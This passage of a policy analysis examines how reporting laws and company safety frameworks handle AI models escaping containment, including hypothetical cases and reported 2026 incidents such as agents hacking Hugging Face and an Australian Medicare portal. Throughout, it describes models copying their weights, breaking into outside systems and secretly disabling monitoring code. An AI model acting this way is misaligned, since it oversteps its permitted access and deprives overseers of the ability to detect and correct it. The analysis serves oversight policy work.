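Summaries are also slow. If the developer sent one on 15 February 2027 and the next is due on 15 May, Cal OES might first read about the March tampering 75 days after the developer found it. The act mentions written updates "as appropriate" but does not specify when one is appropriate. Kwon and Casper raise a related problem. If a company assesses a model in January and then fine-tunes it every day, the model may differ substantially by March, even though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's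 own criteria.

The public will not see the summaries, because Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know and they are exempt from the state's public records law. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements to address opponents' concerns. The act lists incident reports and whistleblower reports as documents Cal OES may pass to the legislature and other agencies, but it does not list the summaries.

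The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duty, with two useful differences. A developer needs the state office's agreement to use a schedule other than every three months, and the office may share the summaries with other government bodies. The act also seems to contain a drafting error. Its exemption from the freedom of information law refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature must have intended it.

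### What the published framework must cover

Large frontier developers in both states must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Case D closely fits this description. The framework must also cover the protection of unreleased weights from transfer by "internal or external parties", which is relevant to cases A and B, although it is debatable whether a model counts as a party.

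California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so a few general sentences that satisfy California might not be enough in New York. In both states, a company can redact the published version to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

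A developer must also review its risk assessments before it decides to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines that word. A company could let a small research team use a model for months and claim the use was not yet extensive, even if the team had access to the company's most sensitive systems.

The company has to follow its own framework. If the framework promises that a person will examine every attempt to disable monitoring, and nobody examines the tampering in case D, the company has broken the law whether or not the tampering was a critical safety incident. This gives companies a reason to promise little. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

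### No general duty to look for attempts

Neither state expressly requires a developer to monitor its models for escape attempts or sabotage. The closest provision requires a large developer's framework to cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The company decides how closely to monitor, and a framework that relied on engineers to notice problems during their work might well comply. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less does not need a framework. OpenAI has asked California to add a monitoring duty.

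The effect on case D is perverse, because a developer that monitors less can report later. Two developers' models might tamper with monitoring code on the same day. One developer reviews every change to that code, finds the tampering on 1 March and has to report it to California by 16 March. The other reviews nothing and learns of the tampering on 1 September, when an unrelated failure leads an engineer to the altered file. Its report is due on 16 September, and it has missed no deadline. If it never finds the tampering, it never has to report it. The second developer is liable only if it promised a review in its framework and didn't carry it out, or if it misled people about its monitoring.

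Europe comes closer to imposing a real duty. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and report serious incidents, and signatories to the Code must look for them. But these rules mainly concern harm, and they help only if the Act covers the internal model.

Officials have few ways to check. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where American regulators have inspectors on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. Users and outside researchers may notice problems with a released model, but only the company's staff are in a position to notice problems with an internal one. New York's register lists large developers, but not which models they run internally or what those models can do.

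### Who may speak up under SB 53

If a company finds case D and keeps quiet, an employee is the most likely person to reveal it. SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53's transparency and reporting rules, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

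The second ground is hard to meet because catastrophic risk keeps its usual threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reads this threshold as excluding a danger to 49 people. It also argues that the difficulty of calculating whether a risk meets the threshold may discourage employees from speaking up.

Other staff have narrower protection under California's older whistleblower law. It covers any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, including violations of SB 53, as the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* notes. In case D, any employee who reasonably believes that the company should have filed a report can tell the authorities that it did not. In case A, the company probably had no duty to report, so there may be no violation to disclose. An engineer who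 still thinks the model is dangerous is then protected only if they are a covered employee and their concern meets the catastrophic threshold.

It is unclear which employees are covered. LawAI suggests that the definition might extend to anyone responsible for information security, since the chapter counts theft of weights that causes a loss of property as a critical safety incident. It might instead cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. An employee would have to guess whether they were covered before speaking, and might learn the answer only from a court.

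Large developers must also provide an internal channel where covered employees can report concerns anonymously. The company has to update the person who made the report every month and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. The channel is valuable in a case like D, where the team that found the tampering may disagree with its managers about how serious it was. But LawAI warns that a company could often work out who made a report, especially if few people can use the channel. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but the chapter protects employees against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause.

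Neither route protects someone who goes to a journalist. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million. The threat of a lawsuit is a better deterrent. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

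Critics have focused on who lost protection before the bill passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The Assembly committee's analysis confirms that lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections. This is a serious gap because developers often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to LawAI, it covers contractors and applies to significant harm to even one person. A contractor who discovers case D in a Manhattan office may therefore be better protected than one in San Francisco, who would first have to persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

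## When the model reaches another organisation's systems

If a model never leaves the developer's own systems, only the developer's staff may know what it did. Once it enters another organisation's computers, that organisation has its own logs, and perhaps customers whose data the model has read. Older laws on data breaches, cybersecurity and securities then apply much as they would to a human break-in, regardless of how much computing power went into the model or whether the developer had released it. But these laws mostly place the duty to report on the victim, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

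These laws matter most in case C, where agents break into another company during a test. They could also matter in case B if the model broke into the server that received its weights.

### Triggers and deadlines

Suppose the developer in case C telephones the victim at once, so that both know of the break-in by 09:00 on 1 March 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | Deadline | Last day in case C |
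|---|---|---|---|---|
| California data-breach law | An unauthorised person acquires unencrypted personal information | The business that owns or licenses the data | 30 days to tell affected residents | 31 March |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation that controls the data | 72 hours to tell the data protection authority | 4 March |
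| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | A significant incident | Covered organisations | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | 2 March and 4 March |
| CIRCIA, a US federal law | A substantial cyber incident | Covered critical infrastructure companies | 72 hours, once a final rule is in force | 4 March, if it is |
| US securities rules | A material cybersecurity incident | Companies that file reports with the SEC | Four business days after deciding that it is material | 5 March, if the company decides on 1 March |

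California's breach law covers a limited set of data, such as a name combined with a Social Security number or medical information, or the username and password for an online account. Agents that copy only source code don't trigger it. The 30-day limit is new in 2026, and a business can take longer if the police ask it to, or if it needs to establish the scope of the breach and secure its systems. It must also send a copy of the notice to the attorney general if the breach affects more than 500 residents. A business that argued that software is not an "unauthorised person" would probably fail, because the developer is a legal person and its agents obtained the data.

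The GDPR is broader because it counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, and a breach includes access as well as copying. The organisation must also tell the people concerned without undue delay if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches and allowing 96 hours to give it, so companies should check whether this has become law.

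NIS2 applies whether or not an incident involves personal data. It covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, as well as central government. Each member state applies it through its own legislation. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. This is wider than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires actual harm. A hospital may therefore have to report that agents obtained administrator access to its network, even if they did nothing with it.

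Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies do not have to report under it until a final rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target date for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026. A victim in March 2027 would first have to check whether the final rule had taken effect. The proposed rule covers larger companies in sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, so it might apply to some AI developers as well as to their victims.

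### What the victim can know

All of these deadlines apply even if the victim has not identified the intruder. That helps the people whose data is at risk, but the first official report may describe an ordinary hack. In July 2026, KQED reports, Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to a test. By then Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 automated actions and suspected an AI agent. When OpenAI came forward, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data, which decides most questions under breach law.

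The victim's report also goes to officials who deal with privacy or cybersecurity, who will want to know which records the intruder reached and whether the vulnerability has been fixed. They have little reason to ask why the model left its test environment or whether the same weights are running elsewhere. Only the developer can answer those questions, and in case C it probably has no duty in California to answer them unless the agents deceived it.

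These laws also don't generally require the developer to tell the victim. The GDPR requires a processor, a company that handles data on another's behalf, to alert the organisation it works for. California likewise requires a business that maintains data it does not own to notify the owner of a breach immediately. Both rules were written with suppliers in mind, and a developer whose agents broke in from outside is not a supplier. If the agents copied customer records to the developer's servers, a lawyer could argue that the developer now maintains data it does not own and must notify the owner. This argument is untested and stretches the wording of the law, but a developer that finds such records in its logs would be foolish to assume it would fail.

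### When the developer must report too

Securities law is the most likely source of a reporting duty on the developer itself. The SEC's 2023 disclosure rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. When it adopted the rule, the SEC explained that an accidental occurrence can qualify even without malicious activity. An agent that defeats its developer's internal controls on the way to another organisation's systems seems to fit this definition. The company must then decide, without unreasonable delay, whether a reasonable investor would consider the incident important, and disclose it if so.

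For a listed developer, case B may be easier to decide than case C. If a model has copied its own weights to a stranger's server, the company has lost exclusive control of what may be its most valuable asset, and it would struggle to call that loss immaterial. It would have to tell the public within four business days of deciding the loss was material, although neither state's AI law clearly requires a confidential report. A blocked transfer, as in case A, is unlikely to be material. A privately held developer doesn't have to file these disclosures, however dangerous its model is.

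NIS2 could also apply to a developer that sells cloud services in the EU. If its agents compromised its network and used it to attack others, the developer may itself have had a significant incident. A company that only provides AI models is harder to fit into the directive's list of sectors.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the event from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament on 23 November.

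The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model and had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California). According to OpenAI's later email, the model found a way to run instructions on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials. The information it did reach included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

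OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent activity. On 10 September, at least 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and that an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

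OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but had since learned that it was better to inform them with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. If the breach had gone undiscovered, a reporting duty that fell only on Services Australia would have produced no report.

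### Whether OpenAI broke a reporting duty

On the public facts, the incident probably did not trigger a duty to notify under Australia's privacy law. That law requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach of that information is likely to cause serious harm. The agent seems to have reached no personal information. Information Age reports that a briefing for the responsible minister described the breach as low impact, with no regulatory implications.

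Patients might have fared little better if the agent had reached their records. Services Australia would have had 30 days to assess a suspected breach, but it had no reason to suspect one until it read the email in September, about twelve weeks after the access. Its record with that deadline is also poor. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes an audit that found it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025.

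Australia's critical infrastructure law sets shorter deadlines of 12 hours for the most serious incidents and 72 hours for others. These also apply to whoever is responsible for the infrastructure, and a public statistics site would be unlikely to qualify as critical.

No AI-specific rule in California, New York or the EU requires a developer to warn a foreign government whose website its model has entered. The Medicare incident does not fit California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody has reported an injury or any deception of OpenAI's own staff. The EU's Code of Practice might have required a report within five days if the AI Act covered the unreleased model, but that report would have gone to the EU authorities in Brussels.

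At the time of the hearing, the Australian government was still considering whether the access itself was unlawful. Laws against hacking prohibit unauthorised access but do not usually require the person responsible to report it. They also tend to depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them harder to apply when an agent chose the method and its developer learned of it two months later.

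In practice, a developer may struggle to know whom to tell. OpenAI's email reached the right agency, but through a channel meant for outsiders who report bugs, and the agency's staff then spent several days checking a vulnerability that OpenAI already understood. Even a strict reporting deadline would have achieved little if that email had been enough to meet it. Once officials knew about the breach, they didn't want immediate publicity either. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent.

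### What enforcers have used instead

American officials have mostly used general investigative powers to pursue the July attack on Hugging Face. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), about the attack. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that they demanded records of the company's response and of any earlier case in which its agents had entered a system without permission. They also warned that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence.

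California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went furthest. He announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the announcement of the suit, names two claims:

- a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the safety or rights of a whole community;
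- breach of the Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

Although SB 53 is not a separate claim, it could enter the case through the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. The announcement does not mention SB 53 or accuse OpenAI of missing a reporting deadline, but it alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 forbids similar conduct by large developers.

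Bonta probably chose the claims he thought the state could prove. Under SB 53's reporting rule, he would have to show that the attack met one of the four grounds, after a state official had told legislators that it did not. Under the older law, he can argue that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight and did not provide them. That argument would be harder to make against a company that had promised nothing about safety, though the nuisance claim would remain.

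The penalties also differ from those under SB 53, which go up to $1 million per violation. The complaint seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as well as court orders and the surrender of profits, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, but it could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement to each user. A court order may matter more than the money, since it could in principle require OpenAI to monitor its tests or disclose future escapes.

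The investigation has also revealed information that was not in any public report under SB 53. According to the complaint, quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than it had disclosed publicly. Bonta's announcement calls these "cyber incidents", which goes further than the admission. IBTimes UK points out that the figure is OpenAI's own count of lost control, not of confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the episodes may have harmed nobody.

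The state seems to have learned little beyond the total. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop passage repeated in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies being secretive and points to its published technical report and the independent one. Its spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

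The complaint also notes that in early October OpenAI reported that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is much closer to case D than to case C. If agents actually did this and hid it from staff, SB 53's deception ground might apply, depending on the risk it demonstrated. Bonta could then have a stronger reporting claim than the Hugging Face attack offers, even without an outside victim.

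The Federal Trade Commission, which has its own inquiry into AI developers, can also act against deceptive statements about safety. But the FTC Act contains no general duty to report incidents, so the commission, like Bonta, would mainly check whether a company's voluntary disclosures were true.

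## What companies promise to report and what they have disclosed

When no law requires a report, officials and the public depend on what a developer has promised to disclose and on whether it keeps that promise. Most commitments in the largest developers' safety frameworks depend on what a model can do, and few cover events such as a caught escape attempt.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, is the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Its main disclosure commitment is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of Anthropic's models and the measures against them. Each report covers all of the company's public models, but it covers an internal model only if Anthropic judges that the model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier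 reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research.

An escape attempt does not trigger a Risk Report, but the next scheduled one might include it. Anthropic commits to describing noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed, even temporarily, from how it had previously described them. Case D (hidden tampering with monitoring code) fits this commitment quite well, because the model disabled part of a safeguard. In case A (the blocked copying of weights), the safeguards worked, so the attempt would count only as further evidence about the model's behaviour, which Anthropic includes "as appropriate".

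If Anthropic published a report on 28 February 2027, the next would not be due until 28 August, 180 days after the developer in case D found the tampering. For an internal model, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis sooner, within 30 days of determining that the model could pose misalignment or research risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. If it reached that conclusion about case D on 10 March, it would have to publish by 9 April. The 30 days start when the company reaches its own conclusion, so a slow investigation delays publication.

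Anthropic can redact a Risk Report to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and "aim to" justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and some of them might object if the public version hid a serious incident. An outside review is compulsory in two situations:

- the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and the redactions remove information important for judging the risk;
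- the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect company directors, asks for one.

The policy does not commit Anthropic to telling a government about an incident. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an earlier version committed Anthropic to notifying a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. The July 2026 version does not include this commitment. The earlier commitment depended on the model's abilities, so an escape attempt alone would not have triggered it.

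If an employee reports a breach of the policy, and Anthropic confirms both the breach and a material safety risk, it must promptly tell its board but only "may" tell the public.

Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025. The company describes it as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The framework covers sabotage, loss of control and the company's response to safety incidents.

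### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also do so during development. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents and no commitment to notify governments. OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans, escalation thresholds and on-call staff for AI safety incidents, but these are internal measures.

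On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework has a section on critical safety incidents that covers detection, investigation and external reporting. Because the document is about legal compliance, its reporting rules presumably follow the statutory triggers and deadlines. If so, it adds little in cases A and B, where California's definition is the obstacle.

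The changes OpenAI announced after the attack on Hugging Face were mostly about containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. Better monitoring should help the company notice attempts, but it does not commit the company to reporting them. The Next Web pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if California declined its request to make such monitoring compulsory.

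Google DeepMind has come closer to promising to warn governments. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a "critical capability level", the point at which Google thinks it could cause severe harm, and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google would do this only if sharing the information would make frontier AI safer.

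The clause sets no deadline and leaves Google to decide almost everything else, including whether the risk is unmitigated, which authority is appropriate and whether sharing would help. In case A, Google could reasonably say that its controls had mitigated the risk. That would be much harder to argue in case B (the successful copying of weights), at least if the model had reached a critical capability level. Even then, Google could decide not to share information without clearly breaking its commitment, because it has said only that it aims to share it. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Google updated the framework to version 3.1 in April 2026, so the wording of this clause may have changed.

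Meta issued its Advanced AI Scaling Framework in the same month. The Future of Life Institute says the framework covers loss of control, cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks, and includes plans for internal use as well as release. Meta treats loss of control as a young field that needs more research, including on containment. It mentions engaging with governments as a way to learn about possible threats. The institute's November 2025 review, which predates the framework, found no commitment by Meta to report incidents or notify governments.

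| Document | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Regular schedule | The public | Every 3–6 months | Redactions |
| Anthropic, same policy | An internal model's risks greatly exceed those already analysed | The public | 30 days | Anthropic decides when this is so |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | None found in the November 2025 review | None | None | Not applicable |
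| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Critical safety incident | Presumably the authorities named in law | Presumably the legal deadlines | The legal definitions |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Critical capability level with unmitigated risk to the public | "Appropriate" authorities | None | "Aim to" |
| Meta, earlier framework (July 2025) | None found in the November 2025 review | None | None | Not applicable |

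Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported the most specific arrangement in the 2025 review. It told the institute that it had a 24-hour protocol and a list of named contacts for communicating with government agencies. Such a list is easy to prepare and would have been useful in the Medicare breach.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The companies have also agreed to tell each other about some dangers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and have signed its information-sharing agreement. The Future of Life Institute lists the three kinds of information it covers:

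- vulnerabilities that could compromise the safety or security of an AI system;
- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them;
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale.

An escape attempt could fall under any of these. If the model in case A used an unknown flaw in common software to reach its weights, other developers would want to fix the same flaw. Case D could count as a worrying capability, though a company might see it as a fault specific to its own model and keep it private. The institute found it unclear how the agreement works in practice, so it is hard to know whether members have ever shared such an incident.

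Sharing information with competitors could prevent a repeat, since a developer that hears about a new trick can search its own logs for it. But it doesn't inform a government, and it may not inform the victim in case C (the break-in during a test). Anthropic reports that the forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with a broader range of outside organisations, which might eventually help companies like Hugging Face.

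### The White House accord

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. It adds little on incident reporting, since its reported milestones include no deadline for telling the government about an escape. Its outside auditors might find an attempt in a company's records, as auditors under the Illinois law could. The accord might also make it harder for a company to keep an incident from its own board, which would help a little if the team that found the attempt disagreed with its managers about what to do.

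### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer that breaks its own published framework, even though the company chooses most of the commitments in it.

This could extend the duty to report well beyond critical safety incidents. If a developer's framework promised to tell Cal OES within five days about every blocked attempt to copy model weights, the developer would have to report case A by 6 March 2027, although the statute itself would probably require no report. Anthropic welcomed this part of the law in December 2025, writing that companies would no longer be able to abandon such commitments quietly.

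A dispute over a coding model shows that these promises may be hard to enforce. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group alleges that the Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for a model at this level and that OpenAI released the model without them. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, so they address the kind of conduct in case D.

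OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In its view, the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect ones.

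The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had this ability, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. It also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. That is better than offering it only after a complaint, but customers received it no earlier than the model itself.

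The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so an inquiry could have begun and ended without the public knowing. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI does not directly address whether the company broke its framework in February.

Both sides had an arguable reading, which makes enforcement harder. A court can penalise a company for missing a promised deadline much more easily than for misjudging whether a model is autonomous. It would also struggle to penalise Google for not sharing information that Google had only aimed to share. The companies most willing to promise prompt reports therefore take the greatest legal risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor because a company can adopt a plan of its own choosing and change it as needed.

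Whether the state can enforce a promise also depends on which document contains it. If Anthropic published a Risk Report late, the state would first have to show that the voluntary policy was part of the company's SB 53 framework, and Anthropic has deliberately kept the two separate. OpenAI has had a similar arrangement since May. It says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, while its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to its legal duties. A complaint like the Midas Project's might now first have to show that the broken rule was one of those parts.

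The voluntary documents still matter legally because a company that publicly claims to follow one but doesn't may be making a misleading statement of the kind Bonta alleges in his lawsuit.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. KQED reported in July that, according to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. Companies could also weaken or abandon a promise to report escapes, most likely when there were more escapes to report.

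### How quickly the 2026 incidents became public

The companies have disclosed more than these documents required. The table lists six incidents from 2026. Dashes mark dates that KQED, Mission Local and The Next Web did not give in their accounts. The last column counts from the start of the event because the date a company learned of it is rarely public.

| Incident | Date of event | Company knew | Public disclosure | Who disclosed first | Delay from start of event |
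|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's statement |
| OpenAI model leaves its sandbox and posts to GitHub | – | – | 20 July | OpenAI | – |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website | From 11 May | – | September | Reuters | At least 113 days |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | – | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 days |
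| Meta model enters an outside organisation's systems | – | – | 5 August | Meta | – |
| Google incident | May | – | About 19 September | Press reports, which Google then confirmed | About 111–141 days |

The start date for the German website assumes that the site was DseWiki, the developers' site where researchers found agents active from 11 May. The range for Anthropic depends on when in April its first incident took place, and the range for Google on when in May.

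New York's 72-hour limit and California's 15-day limit both run from when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI's public statement on the Hugging Face attack came within both limits, two days after the security alert of 19 July and one day after OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. The delay was longer if the event to be reported is the earlier escape. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July over an outage that the agents had caused, and made its statement 16 days later, one day past California's limit. If the time ran from late May, when an internal team saw the forbidden internet access, the delay was more than seven weeks.

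For the other incidents with a known month, more than 90 days passed between the start of the event and its disclosure, so the company was slow either to notice the incident or to disclose it. Only slow disclosure would break a reporting deadline, so a company that found an April incident on 28 July and announced it on 30 July would have met both limits. Officials learn of the incident equally late either way. The Medicare breach is a clearer example of slow disclosure, because OpenAI had documented it weeks before emailing the agency.

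OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their main incidents before announcing them publicly, so the table probably overstates how long some officials waited to hear. It may be accurate for victims who were not among the first to be told.

The developer was the first to disclose in only three of the six incidents. Those three disclosures came on 20 July, 30 July and 5 August, all within three weeks of Hugging Face's announcement. Anthropic's incidents had begun in April. Hugging Face's announcement may have led other companies to search their records, or made them think silence had become riskier. Either explanation suggests that voluntary disclosure depended partly on a victim noticing the intrusion and being willing to talk about it.

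Government testers can also make an incident public. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* explains that Anthropic's models got online because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test. An outside tester has less reason than the developer to stay silent, but it sees only the models and tests it has access to.

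### What the table leaves out

The table includes only disclosed incidents, so it cannot show how often models escape or what share of escapes become public. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and warned that others, including Google DeepMind and Meta, could have had failures without disclosing them. Within about two months, both Meta and Google had confirmed incidents.

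The table appears to omit most of OpenAI's losses of control. The company admitted more than 80 to California, and the three OpenAI incidents in the table make up less than 4% of that total if each counts as one. Many of the others may have been minor.

The incidents missing from the table probably also differ from those in it. At least five of the six reached systems outside the company, where outsiders could notice them. Mission Local describes the Meta incident, like Anthropic's, as unauthorised access to another organisation's live systems. None of the five resembles case A or case D, in which all the evidence stays inside the developer. OpenAI's October report on agents that could disable monitoring comes close to case D, but the company chose when to publish it and how much to include. The table may therefore make companies look more open than they are about attempts that outsiders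 cannot see.

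## Writing a rule that covers attempts

California's and New York's laws miss most caught attempts because three of the four grounds in their shared definition depend on harm. Because a rule with no threshold would cover every command that a sandbox blocks, a legislature that wanted reports of cases A to D would have to replace the harm condition with a different one. Lawmakers in both states had written rules like this before they settled for the present one.

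### SB 1047 and the risk test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. It would have required developers to report "AI safety incidents". Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, summarises these as incidents that "demonstrably increase the risk that critical harms will occur" in one of four ways:

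- the model acts on its own in a way that no user requested;
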